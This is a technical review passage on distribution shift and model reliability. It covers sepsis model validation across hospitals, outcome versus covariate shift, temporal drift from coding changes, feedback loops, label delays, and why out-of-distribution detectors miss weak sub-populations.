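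In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It did better than the first version in all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But its performance still varied widely between sites, even though each had fine-tuned the model beforehand.

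| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Score at which the model detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

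The model's alerts were less often correct at Michigan than at MetroHealth because it raised false alarms for 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 4% of MetroHealth's. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, which alone would have made alerts there more reliable. With MetroHealth's specificity, Michigan's positive predictive value would have been about 39%. Cut-offs also transfer poorly between sites. A cut-off of 14 already missed at least 40% of Michigan's cases, so MetroHealth's cut-off of 35 would have missed even more.

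Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is harder to predict. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large specialist centres, where patients stay longer and have more complex illnesses. Laboratory routines also mattered. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and this rule excluded 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30.1% at Michigan. The reported figures leave out these cases, which doctors would have wanted the model to find.

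Another likely reason is that some hospitals see more patients who are easy to rule out. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one locally trained copy of the second version across the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area. Its AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Including many such visits raises the AUC without making the model better at ranking admitted patients. In the four-system study, the median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUC was highest, and roughly a day at the other two.

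How a hospital defines sepsis can matter as much as who its patients are. Dutta and colleagues scored the same 198,494 visits against three standard definitions:

- Sepsis-3, which researchers use most and which the model had learned to predict, gave an AUC of 0.89. Under it, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.
- SEP-1, the basis for hospital quality reporting in the United States, gave 0.94, with sepsis in 1.2% of visits.
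- The Adult Sepsis Event, a definition for public health surveillance, gave 0.85, with sepsis in 2.0% of visits.

The patients and scores were identical, so the nine-point range comes entirely from the sepsis definition. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC differed by only two points between academic, community and small critical-access hospitals. Anyone comparing published results from two hospitals should check whether they used the same definition before attributing a difference to the model.

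Both 2026 studies provide limited evidence about how a model performs when moved to another site. The four health systems each used their own fine-tuned copy, so some of the variation may come from differences between the copies. Doctors there also saw the alerts, which may have affected the labels because Sepsis-3 depends partly on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians did not see the scores.

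### Medical AI inside and outside its home region

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI systems that had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use. Most of the systems worked from scans, endoscopy or similar diagnostic tests. Systems tested in the country or city where they were developed averaged 82.9% accuracy, against 77.3% for clinicians on the same cases. Elsewhere, the systems averaged 74.1% and the clinicians 76.3%.

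The fall from 82.9% to 74.1% compares different studies, with different diseases and systems, and the review did not test whether it was statistically significant. The fall is more persuasive because clinicians' accuracy dropped by only one point, which suggests that the cases outside the home region were not much harder. The AI systems were significantly more accurate than clinicians in the home region. Outside it, the difference was not significant, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. In lower-middle-income countries, for example, clinicians were 5.5 points more accurate than the systems, and this difference wasn't significant either, because only about 5% of the patient groups came from such countries.

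In the review, "in-distribution" means cases from the home region and "out-of-distribution" means all others. These definitions are geographical, and many patients in another city could just as easily have appeared in the training data. The literature search ended in January 2024, so the review does not cover newer systems.

### Does outcome shift dominate in tabular data?

If most failures at new sites come from covariate shift, developers can hope to build one model that works everywhere. Outcome shift is harder to handle, because a prediction that is right for a case at one site may be wrong for the same case at another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that outcome shift is the main problem in tabular data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses American census records and traffic data. They examined 169 moves, mostly from one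 place to another, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and used the method of Cai and colleagues to divide each fall between covariate and outcome shift. Outcome shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of the moves, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.

For example, a model that predicts taxi journeys lost 16.1 points when moved from New York to Bogotá, all of it through outcome shift. For public health insurance, a move from Nebraska to Louisiana led to a 16.5-point loss, 62% of it through outcome shift. When the move was in time, from 2010 to 2017, outcome shift caused only 13% of a 6.4-point fall.

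Researchers suspect that a model can perform differently at another site because its inputs leave out relevant variables, and one experiment supports this. A model trained in California to predict whether people earn over $50,000 was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico. After the researchers added people's ability to speak English as an input, accuracy was 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. Most of the apparent difference in how the inputs relate to income therefore came from a difference between the populations that the original inputs didn't record.

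*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared models across 15 tasks. It found that models lost more accuracy where the frequency of the outcome had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7, but found no clear relation between the loss and its measure of outcome shift. It also reports a correlation of 0.99 between changes in a model's predictions and changes in the inputs, and suggests that covariate shift may explain most of the remaining loss.

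This is weaker evidence against outcome shift than it looks. An outcome can become more or less common because the inputs change or because the outcomes for given inputs change. In the earlier example of patients with identical records, outcome shift alone made the outcome more common. The correlation of 0.99 is almost guaranteed because a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of predictions, however much the true outcomes change. Gardner and colleagues call the finding exploratory and say it needs further analysis.

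The benchmarks also test different kinds of shift. TableShift often divides people by an attribute such as disability, poverty or estimated credit risk, which almost guarantees that the inputs differ. Only three of its tasks divide people by geographic region, and on those the standard models lost 1.3 to 2.6 points. Liu and colleagues considered only drops of more than 8 points. Outcome shift could therefore cause most of the severe failures between places, while the typical move between places does little harm.

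Later work mostly supports this narrower claim. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied 7,650 moves of a model from one American state to another. For health insurance, giving the model 32 labelled cases from the new state raised performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 worst moves. This is consistent with serious outcome shift being concentrated in a minority of moves, but the study shares two authors and its census data with WhyShift.

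Singh and colleagues provide a more independent check because they tested the same move from Nebraska to Louisiana with a different model and method. Accuracy fell by 13.7%, and they found subgroups that lost accuracy through outcome shift and subgroups that lost it through covariate shift. Their outcome test identified a subgroup, about half of Louisiana's cases, in which accuracy fell by 19.4%.

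*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) tried to undo the losses by reweighting the training data to match the new site, which should work if only the mix of inputs or outcomes has changed. Reweighting recovered at most 15% of the lost performance and sometimes made it worse. The paper concludes that covariate or prevalence shift alone can't explain the losses. But it also says there was probably too little data for reweighting to work well, so the failure doesn't prove that outcome shift caused the remaining loss.

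Liu and colleagues expect less outcome shift in images and text because the input usually contains most of what someone needs to label it. That is plausible when a radiologist labels a fracture from the X-ray, but less plausible when the label is a later event, such as death or readmission, which also depends on the hospital's care.

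## How reliability changes over time

A model that stays at one hospital can still receive different cases from the ones it learned from. The patient population ages, surgeons improve and laboratories replace their tests, while the model keeps applying a relation estimated from past records. Two periods at one hospital can differ in the same ways as two hospitals, but the passing of a year is a less obvious occasion to retest the model than a move to a new site.

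### Different cases, or different outcomes for the same cases

Over time, the mix of cases can change (covariate shift), and so can outcomes for similar cases (concept drift). Both seem to have affected EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

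The formula stayed the same, so predicted risk must have risen because surgical patients looked sicker on paper. If actual deaths had remained at 73% of predicted deaths, as at the start, mortality would have risen to about 5.6%. Actual mortality was half that, so a patient with a given record was roughly half as likely to die as before. Better surgery could explain this, but so could more thorough record-keeping, which makes the same patient look sicker.

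The following example shows concept drift on its own. Suppose a model has one input with three possible values, and it predicts the outcome for any value where the outcome's probability was above 50% in the training data. Later, the outcome's probability at one of those values, B, rises from 20% to 60%, and nothing else changes.

| Input | Share of cases | Outcome probability before | Outcome probability after | Model's prediction | Error before | Error after |
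|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 0.2 | 0.6 | No | 20% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 10% | 10% |

The model's overall error before and after the change is

$$0.5(0.1) + 0.3(0.2) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.13, \qquad 0.5(0.1) + 0.3(0.6) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.25.$$

The error has almost doubled, and B has become a weak region. A detector that uses only inputs misses this change, because each input is exactly as common as before, and the model still predicts "yes" for 20% of cases.

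Replacing the model would recover only half of the loss. The best new model predicts "yes" at B and has an overall error of 19%. The other six points remain because an outcome with a probability of 0.6 is harder to predict than one with a probability of 0.2.

In a covariate shift, by contrast, A and B might swap shares while all the original probabilities stayed the same. The error would then rise from 13% to 15%, but the model's answer would still be the best one for every input.

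### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift can be sudden. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one hospital's sepsis model produced more than twice as many alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic as before it, and the hospital had to shut the model down.

Vaccination then lowered the risk of dying from COVID-19. Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) argue in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* that a model trained on patients from before the vaccine would dangerously overestimate that risk afterwards. They didn't measure this, but the reasoning is sound if the model's inputs leave out vaccination status.

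Gradual drift is harder to notice because each year resembles the last. Van Calster and colleagues describe kidney injury models that researchers developed on 2003 data from American veterans' hospitals and tested on patients up to 2012. The AUC stayed at about 0.75, so the models ranked patients about as well as before. But they increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. Their calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the frequency of the outcome, had worsened, and anyone who tracked only the AUC would have missed this.

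Drift can recur. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) lists seasonal changes and activity cycles among the hidden causes of drift in tabular data. For example, sneezing with itchy eyes might mean hay fever in 60% of cases in May and 10% in November. A model trained on equal numbers of cases from the two months, without the date, would predict 35% all year, which is too low for May and too high for November. Adding the month to the inputs solves the problem.

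Fashions can return less regularly. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models to classify the gender of American high-school students from yearbook portraits taken before 1970. The models were more accurate on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Some older styles may have come back, but the study didn't test that explanation.

### Two changes of coding at a Boston hospital

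In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units. Public versions of the hospital's data hide the dates of care, so researchers had usually mixed all the years together when they tested models. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the real years for 21,877 intensive-care stays. They used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the unit and whether the stay would last more than three days. In one set of tests, they trained a new model for each year, starting with 2003, using data from all earlier years.

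After the change, the AUC of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) fell by as much as 0.29 for predicting deaths and 0.10 for predicting long stays. The patients were much the same, but their measurements were now recorded under different codes. Heart rate, for instance, was item 211 in the old system and item 220045 in the new one. A model trained on the old codes therefore processed new patients as if nobody had measured their heart rate.

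The researchers then grouped 181 item codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes fed the same input. The largest falls shrank to 0.06 for deaths and 0.03 for long stays. With the raw codes, most models did not recover quickly, even though each year's model had more data from the new system. One type of neural network began to recover after about two years.

Most of this performance loss arguably comes from out-of-distribution records. A record in which every familiar code is blank may lie outside the support of the training distribution, and an out-of-distribution detector might flag it. Grouping the codes makes new records look like old ones again, so any remaining loss is harder to detect.

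The same hospital's data cover the American switch in 2015 from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which increased the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019. They sorted both sets of codes into common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. For each year, they then trained a model to predict deaths and tested it on every year. The models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch.

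The overall death rate was stable, so prevalence shift doesn't explain the pattern. The new codes had moved some diagnoses and procedures from one chapter to another, and the relation between certain chapters and death had changed. An entry in the same chapter could therefore describe a different kind of patient than before.

The dates in this dataset can be off by a year, which the researchers say may exaggerate the break. They also report that the years split into similar early and late groups whether grouped by the data or by the models' performance. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because any two things that changed steadily over twelve years would tend to split in the same way.

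Changes in medical practice can create weak regions even when the codes stay the same. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, in February 2015, but the researchers detected no shift in the data. At another hospital, the numbers of two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, changed. The AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. These figures are less certain than their published error margins suggest, because the margins reflect only differences between repeated training runs, not the chance variation that comes from having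 few patients in a group.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A model can also alter the data later used to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis may develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. The doctors may respond by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the predicted event doesn't happen, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk.

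Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, the flagged patients have a 40% risk of the event and the other 900 have a 5% risk, so 40 flagged patients and 45 unflagged ones have it. If the warnings lead to treatment that halves the flagged patients' risk, only 20 of them have the event.

| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events among flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
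| Events among other patients | 45 | 45 |
| Share of warnings followed by the event | 40% | 20% |
| Share of events that the model flagged | 47% | 31% |

The model flags the same patients in both columns. It has prevented 20 events but looks worse on both measures. A new model trained on these records might learn that the warning signs are fairly harmless, unless the treatment was among its inputs.

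Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, some who could have lived will die, and their deaths will count as correct predictions. Feedback also occurs in fraud detection, where Helli and colleagues note that fraudsters adapt their strategies to the models.

Feedback can also change the mix of cases. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model that helps doctors diagnose heart attacks, points out that using the model changes both the relation between predictors and outcomes and the kinds of patients in later data. A fall in observed events could therefore mean that the warnings work, that care has improved for other reasons, or that the model was always too pessimistic. Comparing predictions with outcomes cannot separate these explanations without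 information about who received treatment and why.

### How much accuracy models lose

*Wild-Time* was an early attempt to measure change over time across several fields. Yao and colleagues trained models on earlier years, then tested them on held-out cases from those years and on cases from later years. The scores below are for standard training and are percentages of correct answers, except for hospital deaths, where the score is the AUC times 100.

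| Task | Years covered | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a yearbook portrait | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category from a headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Research field from a paper's title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

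The paper's summary reports an average drop of 20%, but these scores fall by an average of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score. Neither figure measures how much a typical model's performance drops, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets in which performance fell substantially.

The result for hospital deaths depends heavily on the model's inputs. The *Wild-Time* model used only diagnosis and treatment codes. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used the same hospital's data but added laboratory results, prescriptions and bedside measurements. They trained models on patients from 2008 to 2010. By 2017 to 2019, AUC had fallen most for sepsis, by 0.090, and less for death and the need for a ventilator. The researchers estimate that, among 100 patients of whom 11 develop sepsis, the older model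 would miss one more case than it did in 2008 to 2010.

More recent evidence is mixed. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predicted suicide attempts among patients with a mental health diagnosis at Mass General Brigham. Their data span both the 2015 coding change and the pandemic. For each test year t, they compared a model from that year with one that was Δ years older, and averaged

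$$\frac{\text{AUC}_t - \text{AUC}_{t-\Delta}}{\text{AUC}_t - 0.5}$$

over the available years. The denominator is the newer model's advantage over guessing, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a 20% loss. Models trained on all the data available at the time lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. Those trained on a single year's data lost more than 17% after eight years. When the researchers tested single-year models at Duke University's hospitals instead, the loss was already 11.5% after two years. Age may not explain all of the decline in the models trained on all past data, because the newer ones also had more data to learn from.

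The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes two other studies that found a decline. Models trained to predict hospital deaths from Maryland records remained useful for over a year and then gradually got worse. There was also strong evidence that models of the risk of heart surgery in the United Kingdom got worse between 2012 and 2019.

Other models have lost little performance over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used data from public hospitals in Hong Kong to train one model on each year from 2008 to 2017, then tested them all on patients from 2018. The oldest model had an AUC of 0.852 and the newest 0.878, while the 2013 model had the highest, 0.881. On the scale that Xiong and colleagues use, the oldest model had lost about 7% relative to the newest.

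Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also found no significant change in AUC when they tested models of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on up to four years of patients, ending in 2021, at two German hospitals. Despite the stable AUC, the share of patients with a sepsis alert at one hospital rose from 11.9% to 17.2% between 2018 and 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. The number of patients with an alert for each sepsis case therefore rose from about seven to ten. The researchers link this rise to longer patient records, which gave the models more observations. They also scored the predictions at the end of each stay, when the models had the most information, so the AUC might have been less stable for earlier warnings.

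Calibration changed for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers hypothesize that this is because the first two labels came from discharge codes, which vary with coding policy, while the third came from laboratory criteria. The veterans' hospital models did lose calibration for kidney injury, though over a longer period.

Calibration may get worse within a short time. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, a small study, tested a model on 152 later patients whose inputs and outcome rate were similar to those in the original data. The AUC was still 0.88, but the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. Overfitting to the original patients can also make predictions too extreme, so time may not be the cause.

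Language also changes. Yao and colleagues mention that "neural network attack" was once a computer security phrase and later became more common in machine learning, so the same words in a title came to suggest a different field. They also cite earlier work by Angeliki Lazaridou and others, who found that language models were worse at predicting text from after their training period, and that the gap widened with time.

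Questions about current facts are a clear case of concept drift. After an election, "Who is the prime minister?" may have a new correct answer even though the wording of the question hasn't changed. A language model that relies only on older training data will give the previous answer. A model that can search the web can find the new answer only if it runs a search.

### Waiting for the outcome

The most reliable way to detect concept drift is to compare predictions with outcomes, which requires waiting for the outcomes. Suppose a model predicts whether patients will have a heart attack within a year, and the relation between inputs and outcome changes on 1 January. The hospital can't measure the new error on patients scored from January to March until the end of March the next year. If it scores 1,000 patients a month, it will have made 15,000 predictions with an outdated model by then.

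A heart attack in February is known before the year ends, but a patient who has had none by February may still have one in November. If heart attacks are spread evenly over the year, only a quarter occur in the first three months. Statistical methods can use such incomplete follow-up, but they need assumptions about the remaining months.

Rare outcomes add to the delay. If 1% of patients have the outcome, 1,000 patients yield about ten events, too few to measure a moderate change in how many the model detects.

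Slow labels also mean that a new model is already out of date when it enters use. Xiong and colleagues predict suicide attempts over one year and measure ageing against a model trained on patients from the test year, which nobody could have had in time. For patients seen in 2019, the last outcomes arrive at the end of 2020, so a model trained on them can enter use in 2021 at the earliest. The 5.1% loss after two years is therefore close to what a hospital should expect in the first year of using such a model, even if it retrains every year.

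A short prediction period doesn't guarantee prompt labels either. The Toronto model predicts death within two weeks, yet Subasri and colleagues still regard timely outcome data as hard to obtain. They also think it impractical to wait for measured performance to fall before updating a model. For medical images, Huang and colleagues point out that tracking performance requires people to keep labelling new cases. The true diagnosis may be visible on the day of the scan, but the hospital can't check the model's prediction against it until someone records it.

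## Why out-of-distribution detectors do not flag these cases

Outcomes can take a year to arrive, but a model's inputs are available as soon as it makes a prediction. An out-of-distribution detector needs only those inputs, so in principle it could warn a hospital on the first day. Developers often set its threshold so that it accepts 95% of data like the training data and flags the other 5%. Which inputs fall in that 5% depends on what the detector's score measures.

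### Five scores and what they measure

An image classifier with K classes computes a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If $f_i(x)$ is the logit of class i for input x, the maximum softmax probability is

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability measures how confident a classifier is in its choice among the known classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used it to predict which images a classifier would get wrong and to recognise images from another distribution. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the AUC was 0.93 for predicting errors and 0.95 for recognising photographs of scenes as out-of-distribution. But a model can be confident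 for no good reason, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

ODIN modifies this score in two ways. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divide the logits by a temperature T, which can be as high as 1,000, and change each pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

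$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = S(\tilde{x};T).$$

At a high temperature every probability is close to 1/K. What remains, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, is mostly the gap between the largest logit and the others:

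$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar{f}(x)}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average logit. ODIN therefore measures how far the winning class is ahead, and the pixel changes tend to widen that lead more for familiar images. In one test, it reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset, which nobody would have for a real surprise, although they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

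The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the mean features $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. With h(x) for the features of an input, the score is

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

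The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, after scaling each direction by how much the training features vary along it. Moving 10 units along a direction with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 1 to the squared distance, while moving 3 units along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 adds 9. A low score means that the input's features are far from those of every known class. For one network, the score detected 90.9% of unfamiliar scenes, compared with 45.6% for ODIN.

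Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score called energy, which combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}.$$

The detector flags inputs with high energy, meaning those whose logits, especially the largest, are small. Logits of 6, 1 and 1 give the same top probability as logits of 10, 5 and 5 (98.7%), but with T = 1 the energies are −6.01 and −10.01. Averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, using energy reduced wrong acceptances from 51% to 33%. Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the density of the inputs. The usual training loss doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes the energy but not the loss.

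The fifth approach estimates the density p(x) with a generative model, which learns to produce inputs like the training data, and flags inputs with low density. It can miss out-of-distribution inputs, even though it looks closest to the definition of out-of-distribution. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

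Even a perfect estimate of the density answers a different question from the one a detector needs to answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the probability that an input comes from elsewhere also depends on how common such inputs are elsewhere. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{out}\mid x)}{P(\text{in}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{out})}{p(x\mid \text{in})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{out})}{P(\text{in})},$$

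and the density of the training data supplies only $p(x \mid \text{in})$. In their example, training data follow a normal curve centred on 0 and new data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true training density gives an AUC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives 0.92, because it flags high values and the new data happen to be high.

### How much of a sub-population a detector can flag

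None of these scores uses the outcome, and the threshold fixes how much training-like data the detector flags. This is enough to limit what any such detector can do. Let a be the share of training-like data that it flags, and p the share of that data in some sub-population. If the detector flags a share r of the sub-population and a share s of everyone else, then

$$a = p\,r + (1-p)\,s \;\ge\; p\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le \frac{a}{p}.$$

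The detector reaches this ceiling only if all its flags fall inside the sub-population.

| Sub-population's share of training-like data | Most it can flag if a = 5% | Most it can flag if a = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 9% | 56% | 11% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

The ceiling also applies to later cases from the sub-population if they resemble its earlier ones. A similar limit applies to any change in the mix of cases. If no kind of input becomes more than W times as common as in training, the detector flags at most W × a of the new cases. At a hospital where no kind of patient is more than twice as common as in training, a detector with a 5% flag rate will flag at most 10% of patients, even if all the additional patients are of kinds the model handles badly.

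The limit is loose for very rare groups. A detector that flags 5% of training-like data could flag every member of a group with a 1% share. Some rare cases do stand out. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes an oddly written 5 that a classifier mistook for a 0. Although 5 was a known class, a detector flagged the image because few training images had similar features. But if a detector with a 5% flag rate catches an entire 1% group, four-fifths of its flags on training-like data will still be for other cases.

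A rare group's inputs may also look like everyone else's. In the earlier example of two groups that need different thresholds, the small group has a 5% share, so the ceiling is 100%. But its inputs are spread over exactly the same range as the large group's, so any detector flags the same share of both.

If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the flag rate does not change at all. The share of cases that a detector flags is

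$$\int \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is flagged}]\;p(x)\,dx = a.$$

The outcome does not appear in this formula. Concept drift that changes only how outcomes depend on inputs leaves p(x) the same, and the scores stay the same as long as the model does, so the result is exactly the same before and after the drift. This also holds within any region of inputs. In the earlier example of concept drift, the error at value B tripled from 20% to 60%. If the model gave the probabilities it had learned, its confidence would be 80% at B and 90% elsewhere. A detector that flags confidence below 85% would flag all of B, or 30% of cases, both before and after the drift. These are the right cases to flag, but the flags would not show that their error rate had risen.

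*GradPCA* (2025) proves more generally that for any detector and any training distribution, there is another distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. The proof uses a distribution that falls in the flagged region no more often than the training data do. An ordinary-looking sub-population can have this property. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) mentions related theorems showing that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general without assumptions about the distributions.

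### An experiment with handwritten fives

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) tested the out-of-distribution detector ODIN on the same images both as a new class and as a familiar sub-population. They used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, about 9% of which are fives. They trained one classifier on every digit except five and another on all ten. Both were 98% accurate on the digits they had learned. The researchers then applied ODIN to a set containing only fives, with the threshold set to accept 95% of images like the training data.

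ODIN detected 80% of fives when the training data had none (AUC 0.96), but only 4% when the training data included them (AUC 0.44). That is slightly below the 5% of ordinary images it flagged, and an AUC below 0.5 means that ODIN tended to rate fives as slightly more familiar than the average digit. Koch and colleagues report the same pattern for other shifts and detectors.

The ceiling explains only part of this failure. The detector could still have flagged 56% of the fives, and its AUC could have been as high as 0.955. (The AUC can't reach 1 because about 9% of the comparisons are between one five and another.) The detector did worse than this because the second classifier had learned to recognise fives, and ODIN gives high scores to images that a classifier recognises easily.

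The classifier that was 98% accurate overall must have got most fives right, however, so ODIN's failure to flag them did little harm. The first classifier got every five wrong because "five" was not among its possible answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ODIN misses a large change in the mix of cases, but weaker evidence about whether it misses errors. Koch and colleagues then tested whole batches of images instead of single ones, including slides from a Camelyon17 hospital where the tumour classifier did worse.

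### New images that look familiar, and familiar images that look new

Out-of-distribution detectors can miss even new classes. Li and colleagues trained a network that classified images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it images of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats because it had not been trained to tell the two apart.

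The same thing can happen within a class. If a network learns no feature that distinguishes two sub-populations, no score computed from its features can separate them. Networks sometimes do learn such features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that simple clustering partly separated pneumothorax cases with a chest drain from those without one.

Even when the useful features exist, the detector has to give them enough weight. Li and colleagues found that choosing the best set of features for each kind of new image raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for one kind made the detector worse at finding others, so choosing them would require knowing in advance which kind will appear.

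Confidence-based scores also have the opposite problem of flagging familiar images that are hard to label. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. A model can reasonably have low confidence in any one label for such an image, even though the image comes from the same distribution as the training data. When Li and colleagues used these scores to separate such images from images of new classes, the AUC was only about 0.6.

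A flag on an ambiguous image can still be useful, because the model may well be wrong about it. But the same flag could also indicate an unknown object, which calls for a different response. More photographs of unknown objects might justify adding a class, but more photographs of crowded desks would not make the right label any clearer.

New inputs can also produce confident predictions. Across 14 image models, detectors that used the models' outputs and accepted 95% of familiar images wrongly accepted more than 60% of new ones on average. A language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 92% of items from a separate question-and-answer dataset.

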